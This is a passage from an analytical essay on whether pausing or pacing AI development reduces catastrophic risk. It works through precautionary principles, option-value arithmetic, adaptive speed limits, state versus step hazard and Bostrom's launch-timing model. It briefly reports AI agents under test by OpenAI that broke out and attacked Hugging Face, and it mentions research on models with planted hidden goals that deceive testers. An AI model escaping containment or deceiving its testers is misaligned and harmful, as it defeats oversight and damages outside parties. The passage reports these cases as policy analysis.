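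His own answer is proportionality, which he divides into two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means that, among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the cheaper ones. He uses the 2003 invasion of Iraq to illustrate consistency. If every version of the principle that would justify a preemptive war also counts against starting one, the principle can't justify the war.

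One version of the precautionary principle is "if an activity could plausibly cause an irreversible catastrophe, stop it". Applied to AI, this rule would forbid a pause if pausing could plausibly cause such a catastrophe, for instance by letting a much more reckless developer reach dangerous capabilities first. Advocates of a pause could limit the rule to threats with some scientific support. It would then allow a pause if there were good evidence that continuing is dangerous and only speculation that stopping is. Opponents could still defeat this argument by producing better evidence of the danger from rivals.

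Proportionality requires a pause to be efficient as well as consistent. If mandatory testing before each release, or a limit on the growth of training runs, would protect people equally well, the less burdensome measure is preferable. Steel adds that nobody may use doubts about this comparison to delay precautions endlessly. Even so, under his version of the principle, pacing is preferable to a pause unless somebody can identify a harm that pacing would fail to prevent.

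### A pause has unforeseeable consequences too

Sunstein's objection and Steel's requirement of consistency lead to a more direct attack on premise 4. If ignorance of the consequences is a reason to stop, it should also be a reason not to pause, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of a pause either. The leading developers have never stopped together for long, so it is hard to predict where their researchers, chips and investors would go, which companies or countries would gain, or what would happen when work resumed. Steigleder and colleagues make the same objection to precautionary arguments about the climate, where measures against warming may also carry catastrophic risks.

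Caution alone may not settle what to do, because two cautious rules can lead to opposite choices. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised a case in which a lake seems to be dying and people could treat it with iron acetate, which would harm the land animals that drink from it. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would save the lake, whether the lake would recover anyway, and whether it is doomed in any case. Suppose the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. The worst result of treatment is −17, because the lake may die anyway, and the worst result of leaving it alone is −12. Under maximin, which selects the option with the least bad worst result, people should leave the lake alone. Another rule, minimax regret, compares how far each option could fall short of the best one available. Treatment could turn out 5 worse than leaving the lake alone, but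 leaving it alone could turn out 7 worse than treatment, so under this rule people should treat it. Scholars have defended each rule as the correct form of precaution, and Hansson favors maximin.

Advocates of a pause have two good replies. The first is that a pause keeps AI at a level of capability people have already lived with for a while, so the near-term effects of pausing are easier to predict than those of a much stronger model. This advantage fades as the pause gets longer, because the rest of the world keeps changing.

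The other reply is that a government can end a pause it regrets, but nobody may be able to withdraw a system that has spread across the internet or a method that everyone has learned. This is usually right, but the difference is one of degree, because a pause can also do permanent harm. Patients can die waiting for a treatment, and a careful developer that gives up its lead may never regain it.

The symmetry objection refutes premise 4 if the premise means that ignorance alone requires people to stop. But it doesn't show that stopping and continuing are equally dangerous, and people can compare the two because they differ in how easily they can be reversed.

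### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices such as whether to build on wild land. A government can leave the land wild and build on it later, but it can't restore the wilderness after building. If it expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, comparing the average payoffs of building and not building today undervalues leaving the land alone. The comparison omits option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open until you know more.

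Suppose a technology has a 70% chance of being good, with a value of 100, and a 30% chance of being irreversibly bad, with a value of -200. Waiting reduces the benefit by 10. After waiting, people either learn whether the technology is good or bad, or learn nothing.

| Plan | If good (70%) | If bad (30%) | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 100 | −200 | 10 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 90 | 0 | 63 |
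| Wait, learn nothing, go ahead | 90 | −200 | 3 |

Giving up the technology is worth 0, and going ahead now is worth more. But if waiting is certain to reveal whether the technology is bad, waiting is worth more than six times as much as going ahead now, because people can abandon a bad technology before it does any damage. If waiting reveals nothing, they lose 7 and gain nothing in return.

With a chance q of learning the truth, waiting is worth 63q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + 60q. This exceeds 10 when q is more than 7/60, or about 12%. In general, if p is the chance that the technology is good, L the loss if it is bad and c the cost of waiting, then waiting pays when

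q(1 − p)L > pc.

The left side is the loss that people can expect to avoid by learning in time, and the right side is the benefit they can expect to give up. (The formula assumes that they would still go ahead if they learned nothing.)

Waiting isn't always better. If the chance of a bad technology is 3% instead of 30%, waiting prevents a loss of at most 6 on average but itself loses 9.7, so going ahead is better even if waiting is certain to reveal the truth. If the chance is still 3% but the loss is 1,000 instead of 200, waiting is better once the chance of learning the truth exceeds about 32%. The argument from speed needs premises 3 and 5 as well as premise 4 because severity and learning both matter.

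People can use the formula with a range of probabilities when they have no reliable ones, which was Gardiner's first condition. If they think the chance that the technology is good lies between 70% and 90%, the minimum chance of learning the truth that makes waiting worthwhile lies between 12% and 45%. Somebody who expects at least an even chance of learning the truth should therefore wait, whichever figure in the range is correct.

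Real evidence is rarely conclusive, though. Suppose waiting yields a safety test that flags half of bad technologies. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as the test wrongly flags no more than about 36% of good ones. So a pause could be worthwhile even if its results were quite unreliable, but it would be a mistake if the research found grounds for alarm in almost every technology.

The table also counts a loss of 200 as twice as important as a gain of 100, and some people would want to give bad outcomes more weight. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) shows how to do this without letting the worst case decide everything. The ordinary average for going ahead starts from the worst outcome, −200, and adds the possible improvement of 300 multiplied by its probability of 0.7, which gives 10. A cautious person might multiply the improvement by the square of the probability, 0.49,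 which gives −53. On the ordinary average, going ahead is better than giving up the technology if the good outcome is worth more than about 86. On the cautious average, the good outcome must be worth more than about 208, and under maximin no benefit would be large enough.

Buchak argues that people can reasonably differ in how cautious they are, and that anyone choosing for others whose attitudes are unknown should presume those people are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She is writing about future generations, but a handful of AI developers taking a risk on everyone's behalf are in a similar position. Her argument therefore supports premise 4 better than maximin does, and under it the downsides of a pause still count.

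### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The calculation doesn't specify how people learn about a technology's dangers, and economists who have studied AI regulation reach opposite conclusions depending on how they assume this learning happens. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), assume that information about the dangers arrives over time regardless of what firms or regulators do. They conclude that firms should adopt the technology gradually, and that faster progress calls for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. This is the closest thing in economics to the argument from speed. A rapidly improving technology has more of its benefits still to come, and people can enjoy those after a delay, when they know more about the danger.

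Joshua Gans, in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), assumes instead that people learn about harms only by using the technology. They then learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is even stronger if society can reverse it after finding problems. In terms of the table, q is 0 and a pause loses 7.

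A limited trial falls between these positions. Suppose people try the technology at a tenth of its full scale, and the trial shows whether it is good or bad but takes as long as the wait did. If the technology is good, they get about 90. If it is bad, they lose 20 instead of 200. The trial is worth 63 − 6, or 57, which is more than waiting without a trial is worth unless the chance of learning by waiting is above 90%. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends something similar. It interprets precaution as gradual expansion, with regulators taking account of what they learn at each step.

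But the trial is better than waiting only if its small scale limits the damage. If a bad technology does its full damage even at a tenth of the scale, the trial is worth 3, no more than waiting and learning nothing. The damage from trying a chatbot in a few hospitals would probably stay small. But a trial of a pathogen that could escape the laboratory, or of an AI that could copy itself onto other computers, may do the full damage before anyone can act on what the trial shows.

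Firms also have reasons to misread what they learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a firm that learns privately about its technology and is keener than society to continue. They warn of "weak optimism", in which the firm grows more confident as long as no disaster occurs, and always has just enough confidence to continue when society, with the same information, would want it to stop. Suppose a technology has a 30% chance of being bad, and a bad one has a 10% chance each year of being revealed as bad. After three years without such a revelation, the chance that it is bad falls only to 24%.

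The proposed remedy is to let the firm do research up to a hard limit at no extra charge. Below the limit, the firm responds fully to bad news because no tax or subsidy distorts its decision. Once it reaches the limit, it can't do more research, however optimistic it is.

### Why an adjustable limit beats a fixed stop

*Technology Speed Limits*, from 2026, extends this model to include learning by waiting as well as learning by doing. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and that each advance is irreversible and increases that benefit or harm. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and compared with society it either bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm wants or what it will discover, so she looks for the policy with the best average outcome in the worst case.

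They arrive at a policy called the adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets each period's ceiling at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information. Their first theorem is that no other policy gives a better guarantee, whatever the firm learns and however keen it is to proceed.

In the worked case, suppose the firm bears only half the harm it causes, so that it gains 100 from a good technology and loses 100 from a bad one. It wants to go ahead whenever it thinks the chance of a good technology is above 50%, but society should go ahead only above 67%. If the firm privately estimates the chance at 60%, it will want to go ahead when it shouldn't, and the ceiling holds it back. If it learns something that lowers its estimate to 45%, it will stop voluntarily, as society would want. A regulator can therefore safely let the firm choose to go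 slower than the ceiling, but not faster.

The second theorem concerns whether a regulator will keep her promises. Suppose she announces a two-year stop and gets convincing evidence of safety after six months. The remaining eighteen months would cost a great deal and protect nobody, so she has good reason to end the stop early, and firms that expect this will prepare for an early restart. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when a technology advances through a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it.

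A stop with a fixed end date can also end too early, if the evidence has become more alarming by then. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter risked both ending too early and lasting too long. With an adjustable ceiling, the regulator can still impose a pause without deciding in advance how long it will last.

The model also allows the two kinds of learning to depend on each other, which earlier mathematical work often ruled out. Some side effects become visible only after a technology has reached a certain level and enough time has passed. Later discoveries can change how people interpret earlier signs. People may therefore learn more from a pause just after a major advance than from a pause of the same length just before it, since they would have something new to observe.

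The theorems assume one firm with no foreign rival, a penalty so large that the firm would never consider exceeding the ceiling, and a regulator who can see how far the technology has advanced. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Their work gives good reasons to prefer an adjustable limit to a fixed stop if a competent regulator exists, but it can't show that AI needs a strict limit today.

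According to the paper, the 2023 letter "seems premature" with hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal about their benefits and dangers. The paper dates from June 2, 2026, so it doesn't account for the attack on Hugging Face the following month. Hindsight is also a weak test of a precaution. In the worked case the technology is good 70% of the time, so most people who waited would later find that it was good, even when waiting was the right decision. The point about learning is a stronger objection to the letter, because it suggests that people would have learned less from six months without larger models than they did from building them.

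### Does safety research need the newest systems?

The same question divides AI safety researchers. Many, particularly at AI companies, believe they need access to frontier systems, the most capable models of the day, to make later ones safe. Anthropic has long given this as a reason for building such models. Some failures can occur only in capable systems. A model that can't plan ahead can't carry out a plan to deceive its testers, so researchers can't use it to study that kind of deception or test defences against it. A method that controls a weak model may also fail on a strong one. If most of the important dangers appear only in more capable systems, a pause would leave researchers studying models that don't have them.

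The usual reply is that researchers could keep studying the current frontier models during a pause in training, and they have plenty left to do. METR, for example, ran out of tasks hard enough to measure Claude Mythos Preview. Writing harder ones takes time and money, but it doesn't require a more capable model. Researchers can also train small models to have a particular flaw, such as a hidden goal, and see whether their tests detect it. These experiments involve building models, but they don't advance the frontier. However, tests that catch a planted flaw may not catch one that arises by itself.

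Another reply is that if making each model safe always required building the next one, developers could never have a safety reason to stop, even just before building a system that nobody could control. At some level of capability, the danger of building a system to study it must outweigh what people would learn.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for both sides of the debate over pausing. Researchers saw how capable agents behave when they break out of a test, which they could not have observed in GPT-4. But the attack harmed an outside company, and the harm might have been far greater if the agents had been much more capable.

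The argument that researchers need frontier systems and the argument that progress is too fast could both be right, if researchers will eventually need stronger models but have not finished learning from the ones they have. In 2023 this backlog of unfinished research was arguably small, because GPT-4 could do few of the things that the letter's signatories feared most. The backlog is larger now that models can find thousands of serious software flaws and attack real companies, so researchers could learn more by waiting now than they could then. How much people would learn also depends on who has access. If a company stops training but keeps its strongest model to itself, only its own staff can study it. Giving outside researchers access would raise the chance of learning without making the model more capable.

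## Does slower development lower the total risk?

The calculations about waiting assumed that nothing goes badly wrong in the meantime. That is reasonable for an invention nobody has built yet, but people waiting for safer AI would still face the risks of the AI they already have. Slower development can therefore raise or lower the total risk, depending on where the danger comes from.

### State hazard and step hazard

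A patient who needs a heart operation runs some risk every month she stays ill, and a separate risk from the operation itself. Delaying the operation adds to the risk from the illness, and makes the operation safer only if surgeons improve in the meantime.

*Hazard* is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and a technology can create two kinds at once. *State hazard* comes from having a technology of a given power in the world, and it builds up with time. *Step hazard* comes from moving to a more powerful version, and it builds up with each advance. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

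Suppose capability F has to rise from 0 to 1. At level F, the state hazard is h(F) per month and the step hazard is k(F) per unit of advance. If technology advances at speed v, the hazard in any month is h(F) + k(F)v. Crossing a small stretch dF takes dF/v months. Multiplying the monthly hazard by that time and adding up over the whole range gives the total hazard:

H = ∫ h(F)/v dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that speed appears only in the state term. Halving the speed doubles that term and leaves the step term unchanged. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), which is a little lower than H because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once.

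In the table, the state hazard is 0.5% a month at every level, and the total step hazard is 0.5 when the crossing takes 20 months.

| Step hazard per month | Months taken | State hazard | Step hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to speed | 20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 45% |
| Proportional to speed | 40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Rises with the square of speed | 40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 36% |
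| Rises with the square of speed | 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 45% |

If step hazard is proportional to speed, each advance is equally dangerous however quickly it comes. Taking 40 months instead of 20 then raises the total risk, unless people use the extra time to remove at least a fifth of the step hazard.

According to premise 2 of the argument from speed, the same advance is more dangerous when people have no time to respond. In effect, this means that monthly step hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. If it rises with the square of speed, halving the speed cuts it to a quarter but doubles the number of months, so total step hazard halves. The safest crossing in this example then takes about 45 months, and one longer than 100 months is more dangerous than the original 20-month crossing. Slowing down lowers the total risk only if the drop in step hazard outweighs the extra state hazard.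 If monthly step hazard is proportional to v^ζ, where v is speed, halving the original speed helps only when ζ is above about 1.3.

This exception supports pacing much better than it supports a pause. Suppose step hazard rises with the square of speed, and developers stop for 20 months and then cross the range in 20 months as before. The chance of catastrophe is 50%, compared with 36% if they go at half speed throughout. If an overhang lets them cross in 10 months after a 30-month pause, the chance is 70%. A pause makes the crossing safer only if people use it to prepare, or if development is slower afterwards.

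The effect of extra time also depends on where in the range it is spent. Suppose the state hazard is 0.1% a month in the lower half of the range and 0.9% in the upper half. With proportional step hazard, spending 20 extra months in the lower half raises the chance of catastrophe from 45% to 46%, but spending them in the upper half raises it to 54%. Going slowly early on therefore adds little risk, although people may also learn less about later dangers from the weaker models.

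All these figures cover only the period before the technology reaches the top of the range. If the finished technology were more dangerous to live with than anything before it, reaching it later would at least postpone that danger.

### The time of perils

Economists have asked the same question about technology as a whole, on a timescale of centuries. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) models how economic growth affects existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. In the model, the risk first rises with growth and then falls. Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity could be in a "time of perils", when it can destroy itself but isn't yet rich enough to spend much on safety.

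*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) rebuilds the argument of Aschenbrenner's earlier paper of the same title. It begins with a model in which hazard, the yearly chance of catastrophe, depends only on the level of technology. If hazard never falls, catastrophe is eventually certain. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37%, and the chance of surviving 5,000 years is below 1%. Humanity can have a long future only if hazard eventually falls towards zero, fast enough that its sum over time stays finite.

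In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, if more advanced technology will eventually make the world safe, people have to pass through every dangerous level on the way, and going faster means spending less time at each. If it won't, a temporary slowdown can't prevent catastrophe, which is certain either way. Stopping permanently is fatal even if further progress would have brought safety, because the hazard stays at its current level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life may have been safer then, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

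This model doesn't explain why hazard would fall, so the next version adds a planner who can give up consumption for safety. Hazard is then proportional to A^α x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. With those values, if technology doubles and people halve the share they keep, they consume as much as before and the hazard halves.

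Societies make this trade only once they are rich, when extra consumption is worth less to them and they have a more valuable future to lose. Hazard therefore rises and then falls as societies grow richer, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve and have also proposed for pollution. The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, is greater than 1. At exactly 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's welfare, and above 1 each doubling adds less than the one before.

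If γ is 1.5, growth is 2% a year and the hazard today is 0.1% a year, the hazard peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of survival from now on is about 65%. A sudden jump ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

By the same arithmetic, a short delay adds very little risk. Holding all technology still for a year would add 0.001 to a total hazard of about 0.43, so it would lower the total if it reduced the rest of the hazard by a quarter of one percent. The finding that stagnation is fatal is therefore a good argument against a permanent ban on progress but a weak one against a pause of a year or two. The simulation also spreads the danger over a long period. In the long run its hazard falls by about 0.4% a year, so it takes roughly 170 years to halve. By contrast, people who worry about AI expect most of the danger to come within a few years.

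A newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), says that the growth rate that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". A business blog, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), quotes a passage explaining that if hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, the safest growth rate may be finite, but is above zero if there is any state hazard. 2PM's conclusion that slowing progress usually makes catastrophe more likely doesn't follow, because a safest rate above zero can still be well below the present one. In the worked case with squared step hazard, crossing the range in 20 months is more than twice the safest pace.

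### Where the case for speed breaks down

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result is weaker when the danger comes from developing technologies rather than having them. The economist Charles Jones compares this kind of development to Russian roulette, where the total risk depends on the number of trigger pulls and not on the time between them. In general, the effect of speed depends on ζ, which measures how steeply the risk per year rises with the pace of development. Without a policy response, faster progress lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, as in Russian roulette, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

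An ideal planner would respond to the extra danger by spending more on safety, which raises the threshold for ζ from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), or 5 with the values in the simulation. The higher threshold supports faster development only if people are already giving up consumption for safety, and in the simulation they don't begin for another 25 years. It also assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that this is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not of safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

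The planner is the most doubtful part of the model. In a 2019 forum discussion titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. AI developers describe their own situation similarly. If rivalry stops people from spending more on safety as they grow richer, growth no longer reduces the hazard as the argument requires.

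Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster growth makes catastrophe certain. Suppose protective measures improve over time regardless of technology, dividing the hazard by (1 + t)² after t years. If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard is finite and people may survive. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard still falls, but too slowly for the total to be finite, so catastrophe is certain. Advocates of a pause see a similar pacing problem in AI.

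The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the earlier model on different grounds. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he argued that new technology plausibly drives the worst risks, whereas the model attributed them to consumption. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's current model, technology raises hazard directly, and they think this answers him. But the model still relies on a planner who reliably pays for safety to bring the hazard down again.

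Another critique, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggests that the argument may fail if risk is low today but will later peak at a very high level, as it might with AI. A high peak alone doesn't defeat the argument, because if everyone has to pass through it and nothing can lower it, passing through quickly is still safer in the long run. But people who care mainly about the next few decades would prefer to reach it later. The critique's better point is that people may be able to lower the peak by spending more on safety without slowing growth.

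### The order in which technologies arrive

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up or slowing down all technology together. An AI pause would slow one technology and leave most others, such as vaccines and batteries, alone. They acknowledge that it may be better to support vaccines and discourage the engineering of pathogens than to change the overall pace of research.

Bostrom calls this approach *differential technological development*. It aims to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing those that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies.

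Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year until a defence arrives in year 20. The total chance of catastrophe is about 10%. If everything develops at half the speed, the danger arrives in year 20 and the defence in year 40, and the total rises to about 18%. At double the speed, it is about 5%. If people delay only the dangerous technology by ten years, or bring the defence forward by ten years, the two arrive together and this risk is eliminated.

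AI is hard to place in such an ordering because it could add to the total risk or reduce it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats superintelligent AI as a step risk. Once it exists, either it causes a catastrophe or it helps to prevent all the others. Delay gives researchers longer to make it safe, but leaves humanity without its help against threats such as synthetic biology. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk and synthetic biology carries a 3% risk that safe AI would remove. If AI comes first, the total risk is 10%, and if it comes second, the total is about 13%. But if waiting lowers the risk from AI to 6%, the total when it comes second is about 9%, so waiting is better.

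McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers the chance by about one percentage point. A year's delay adds only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk from natural causes such as asteroids. Human-made risks add much more, but if they total 0.1% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, delay still removes about ten times as much risk as it adds. However, McAleese hopes only to be right to within a factor of ten, and an error that large could eliminate the advantage.

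### AI and engineered pathogens

For engineered pathogens, slower development would probably do little to lower the total risk. Each experiment with a dangerous virus has some chance of letting it escape, and that chance is much the same whether ten laboratories run their experiments in one year or over ten years. Spreading the experiments out would help mainly if laboratories took less care when busy or safety inspectors couldn't keep up. Otherwise, reducing the risk means cancelling the most dangerous experiments.

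State hazard is also serious for pathogens, because once the instructions for making one are public, people can misuse them until there is a good defence. So the order of development matters more than its speed. Researchers can develop vaccines, disease monitoring and better air filters while dangerous work is on hold, because most of this defensive research doesn't reveal how to make a pathogen.

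With AI, defence and danger are harder to separate, since a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. AI's state hazard can also change while capability stays the same, falling as people patch their software and rising as more people get access to powerful models. Gan assumes that state and step hazard each make up half of the danger from AI developed at full speed, but nobody has measured the split.

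AI's step hazard probably rises more than proportionally with speed, at least when developers release models faster than they can test them. Suppose an untested model has a step hazard of 0.04, and testing steadily lowers this to 0.02 over 12 weeks. If ten models come out six weeks apart, with six weeks of testing each, their total step hazard is 0.3. If they come out 12 weeks apart and are tested for the full 12 weeks, it is 0.2. At 24 weeks apart it is still 0.2, but people live with state hazard for 120 more weeks. Slowing AI development enough for testing and other defences to keep up may therefore lower the total risk, but slowing it further may not.

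Records of accidents and near misses could help settle which assumption is right. It would suggest step hazard if the serious ones cluster in the weeks when companies train, test and first release a new model, and state hazard if they keep happening at a steady rate long after release. July's attack on Hugging Face fits step hazard, because OpenAI was testing the agents at the time, but one case can't show how much of the total risk is of each kind.

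Researchers could compare fast and slow periods to see how step hazard depends on speed. If capability grows twice as fast and monthly incidents in training and testing also double, step hazard looks proportional to speed. If incidents quadruple, step hazard looks closer to proportional to the square of speed. Biologists could similarly check whether laboratory escapes per thousand experiments rise in busy years. Small incidents may be a poor guide to catastrophes, which could have different causes. The comparison would also mislead if companies reported near misses less carefully when rushed.

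## How long a delay is worth its cost?

About 170,000 people die every day. If a delayed technology would have saved many of them, people die because of the delay, even when it lowers the risk of a catastrophe. How long people should wait depends mainly on how quickly waiting makes the technology safer, and on whose lives count.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most detailed case against a long delay in building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who will certainly die without a risky operation. He objects to critics who liken building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette stays alive, whereas everyone alive today will die of something even without superintelligence.

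Bostrom's analysis covers only the interests of people who already exist, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. An impersonal perspective would also include everyone who might be born later. He leaves that for future work, and he writes that his results do not on their own support any particular policy.

In his simplest model, people choose between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, they have 40 years left to live on average. With it, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and therefore about 1,400 years of life. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

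(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

That threshold compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't mean that people should launch an AI with a 96% chance of killing them. Waiting is often much better than either option. Suppose the risk is 90% today and safety research cuts it by about a tenth each year. Launching now gives people 140 years on average, but waiting 15 years gives them about 780. The average is also a misleading forecast at such high risks, because everyone dying at once is by far the most likely outcome. The threshold also depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

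### A rule for when to launch

Bostrom then lets people choose the launch date. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, so people live another 1/m₁ years on average after a success. Let P be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and let s, the safety productivity, be the rate at which safety research lowers that risk for later launches.

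Consider the effect of waiting slightly longer. Some people die before a launch that might have saved them, which costs m₀(1 − P)/m₁ years of expected life for each year of waiting. In return, the launch becomes safer, which is worth sP/m₁, and people live through the waiting time itself, which is worth 1. The cost and the gains are equal when

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

People should wait while the risk is above this threshold and launch once it falls to that level. If the risk starts at P₀, the wait is (1/s) × ln(P₀/P), where P is the threshold. The formula in Bostrom's appendix is this rule solved for the waiting time.

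This example uses m₀ = 0.025 and m₁ = 0.0007, which correspond to 40 and 1,400 years, and a starting risk of 50%. If s is 0.1, the risk falls by about 10% a year and people should wait about nine years, until it reaches the threshold of 19%. If s is 1, the risk falls by 63% a year and they should wait three years, until it is about 2%. If s is 0.01, the threshold is 69%, which is above the starting risk, so they should launch immediately. Waits are longest at intermediate rates of progress, because fast progress soon makes the technology safe enough to launch, and slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths during a delay.

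In the model, even the nine-year wait means that 21% of the people alive at the start die before the launch. Waiting is still better for the average person, whose life expectancy rises from 700 years to about 900.

However, Bostrom's model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay, which makes hurrying look considerably better than it is. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but the current rate is only about 0.8% (170,000 deaths a day among some 8 billion people), because most people are far from old age. Using 0.8% in the formula, with s at 0.1, lengthens the wait from nine years to about 20. The best answer is probably a little below 20, since the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged.

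### Discounting and caution

The basic model treats a year of life in the year 3000 as equal to one next year, but many people care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, and a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18. The 97% threshold then falls to 44%.

Bostrom also considers that life after superintelligence might be better as well as longer, which favours an earlier launch, while risk aversion favours a later one. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, so he uses estimates from health economics in which a lifespan twice as long is worth only about 1.7 times as much.

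The formulas in his appendices give these waits, to the nearest year, for a starting risk of 50%. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | s = 0.01 | s = 0.1 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Add a 3% discount rate | 29 | 12 | 3 |
| Make later life twice as good | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Add risk aversion | 4 | 9 | 3 |

If safety research is very productive, the best delay in the model is about three years under every set of assumptions. If it is very unproductive, the best choice varies between launching immediately and waiting a generation, depending on the assumptions, so the model doesn't support a firm recommendation. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is for superintelligence, and nobody knows the starting risk.

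### Why a pause should come late

Bostrom doubts that safety research stays equally productive over time. Like the safety researchers who want access to frontier models, he thinks people will learn most once they have a system capable of superintelligence, and that the system could also help with the research. He expects very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

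Suppose the risk is 20% when such a system first exists, and s is 2 for the first six months and 0.05 at all other times. A six-month pause then lowers the risk from 20% to about 7%, while the same pause earlier would lower it by only half a percentage point. After the six months, slower progress raises the launch threshold to 32%, so people should stop waiting. Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, people should even speed up the early stage to reach the productive period sooner.

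Safety tests strengthen the case for an adjustable pause over a fixed one. In one testing model, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, averaging 50%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the probability that it fails a test equals its current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. Developers should therefore launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones, though this relies on their being willing to act on a failed test.

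The weak point of the advice is that catastrophe in these models can happen only at launch. A system that is dangerous to deploy may also be dangerous to keep in a laboratory, where staff run it, test it and use it for research, as OpenAI found with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A late pause also means living longer with highly capable AI, which adds state hazard if that hazard rises with capability. Bostrom partly accepts this. He expects that near-superintelligent systems could raise death rates through new weapons or war, and he treats this as a reason to keep the late pause short, but it is equally a reason to doubt that developers should hurry to the point where that pause would begin.

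### How a pause could do harm

The calculations assume that someone can simply choose the launch date. In practice, Bostrom warns, a pause or even a campaign for one could backfire in many ways:

- A pause that comes too early looks pointless afterwards, and people refuse to pause again when it would help. Warnings that nobody heeds have a similar effect if no disaster follows.
- Badly designed rules produce paperwork that slows useful products and crowds out real safety work.
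- Development continues in secret, in less cooperative countries, or in military programmes that a national security exemption protects.
- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value and intensifies the rivalry between states, or an agreement breaks down as they accuse each other of cheating.
- The economy falls into recession, and people who expect less from the future fight harder over what there is.
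- The world remains exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI could have reduced.
- Governments build a powerful apparatus of surveillance and control to enforce the pause.
- Chips and methods keep improving, so an overhang makes the restart more abrupt.
- Some campaigners turn to violence, or AI companies close ranks and push safety researchers aside.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent without anybody having decided that it should.

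He explains the last of these with a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Officials could keep postponing a launch in the same way, particularly if they are healthy enough to benefit from waiting. By the time they are old, younger officials with the same reasons for delay may have replaced them.

The list has no probabilities, so it can't show that pauses do more harm than good. Several items are also effects of campaigning that may already have occurred, whether or not a pause follows. Bostrom acknowledges possible benefits too, such as more money for safety research. He thinks the risks depend on the type of pause. A voluntary delay by a leading developer needs no enforcement agency and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. A worldwide ban prevents work from moving elsewhere but is more likely to become permanent.

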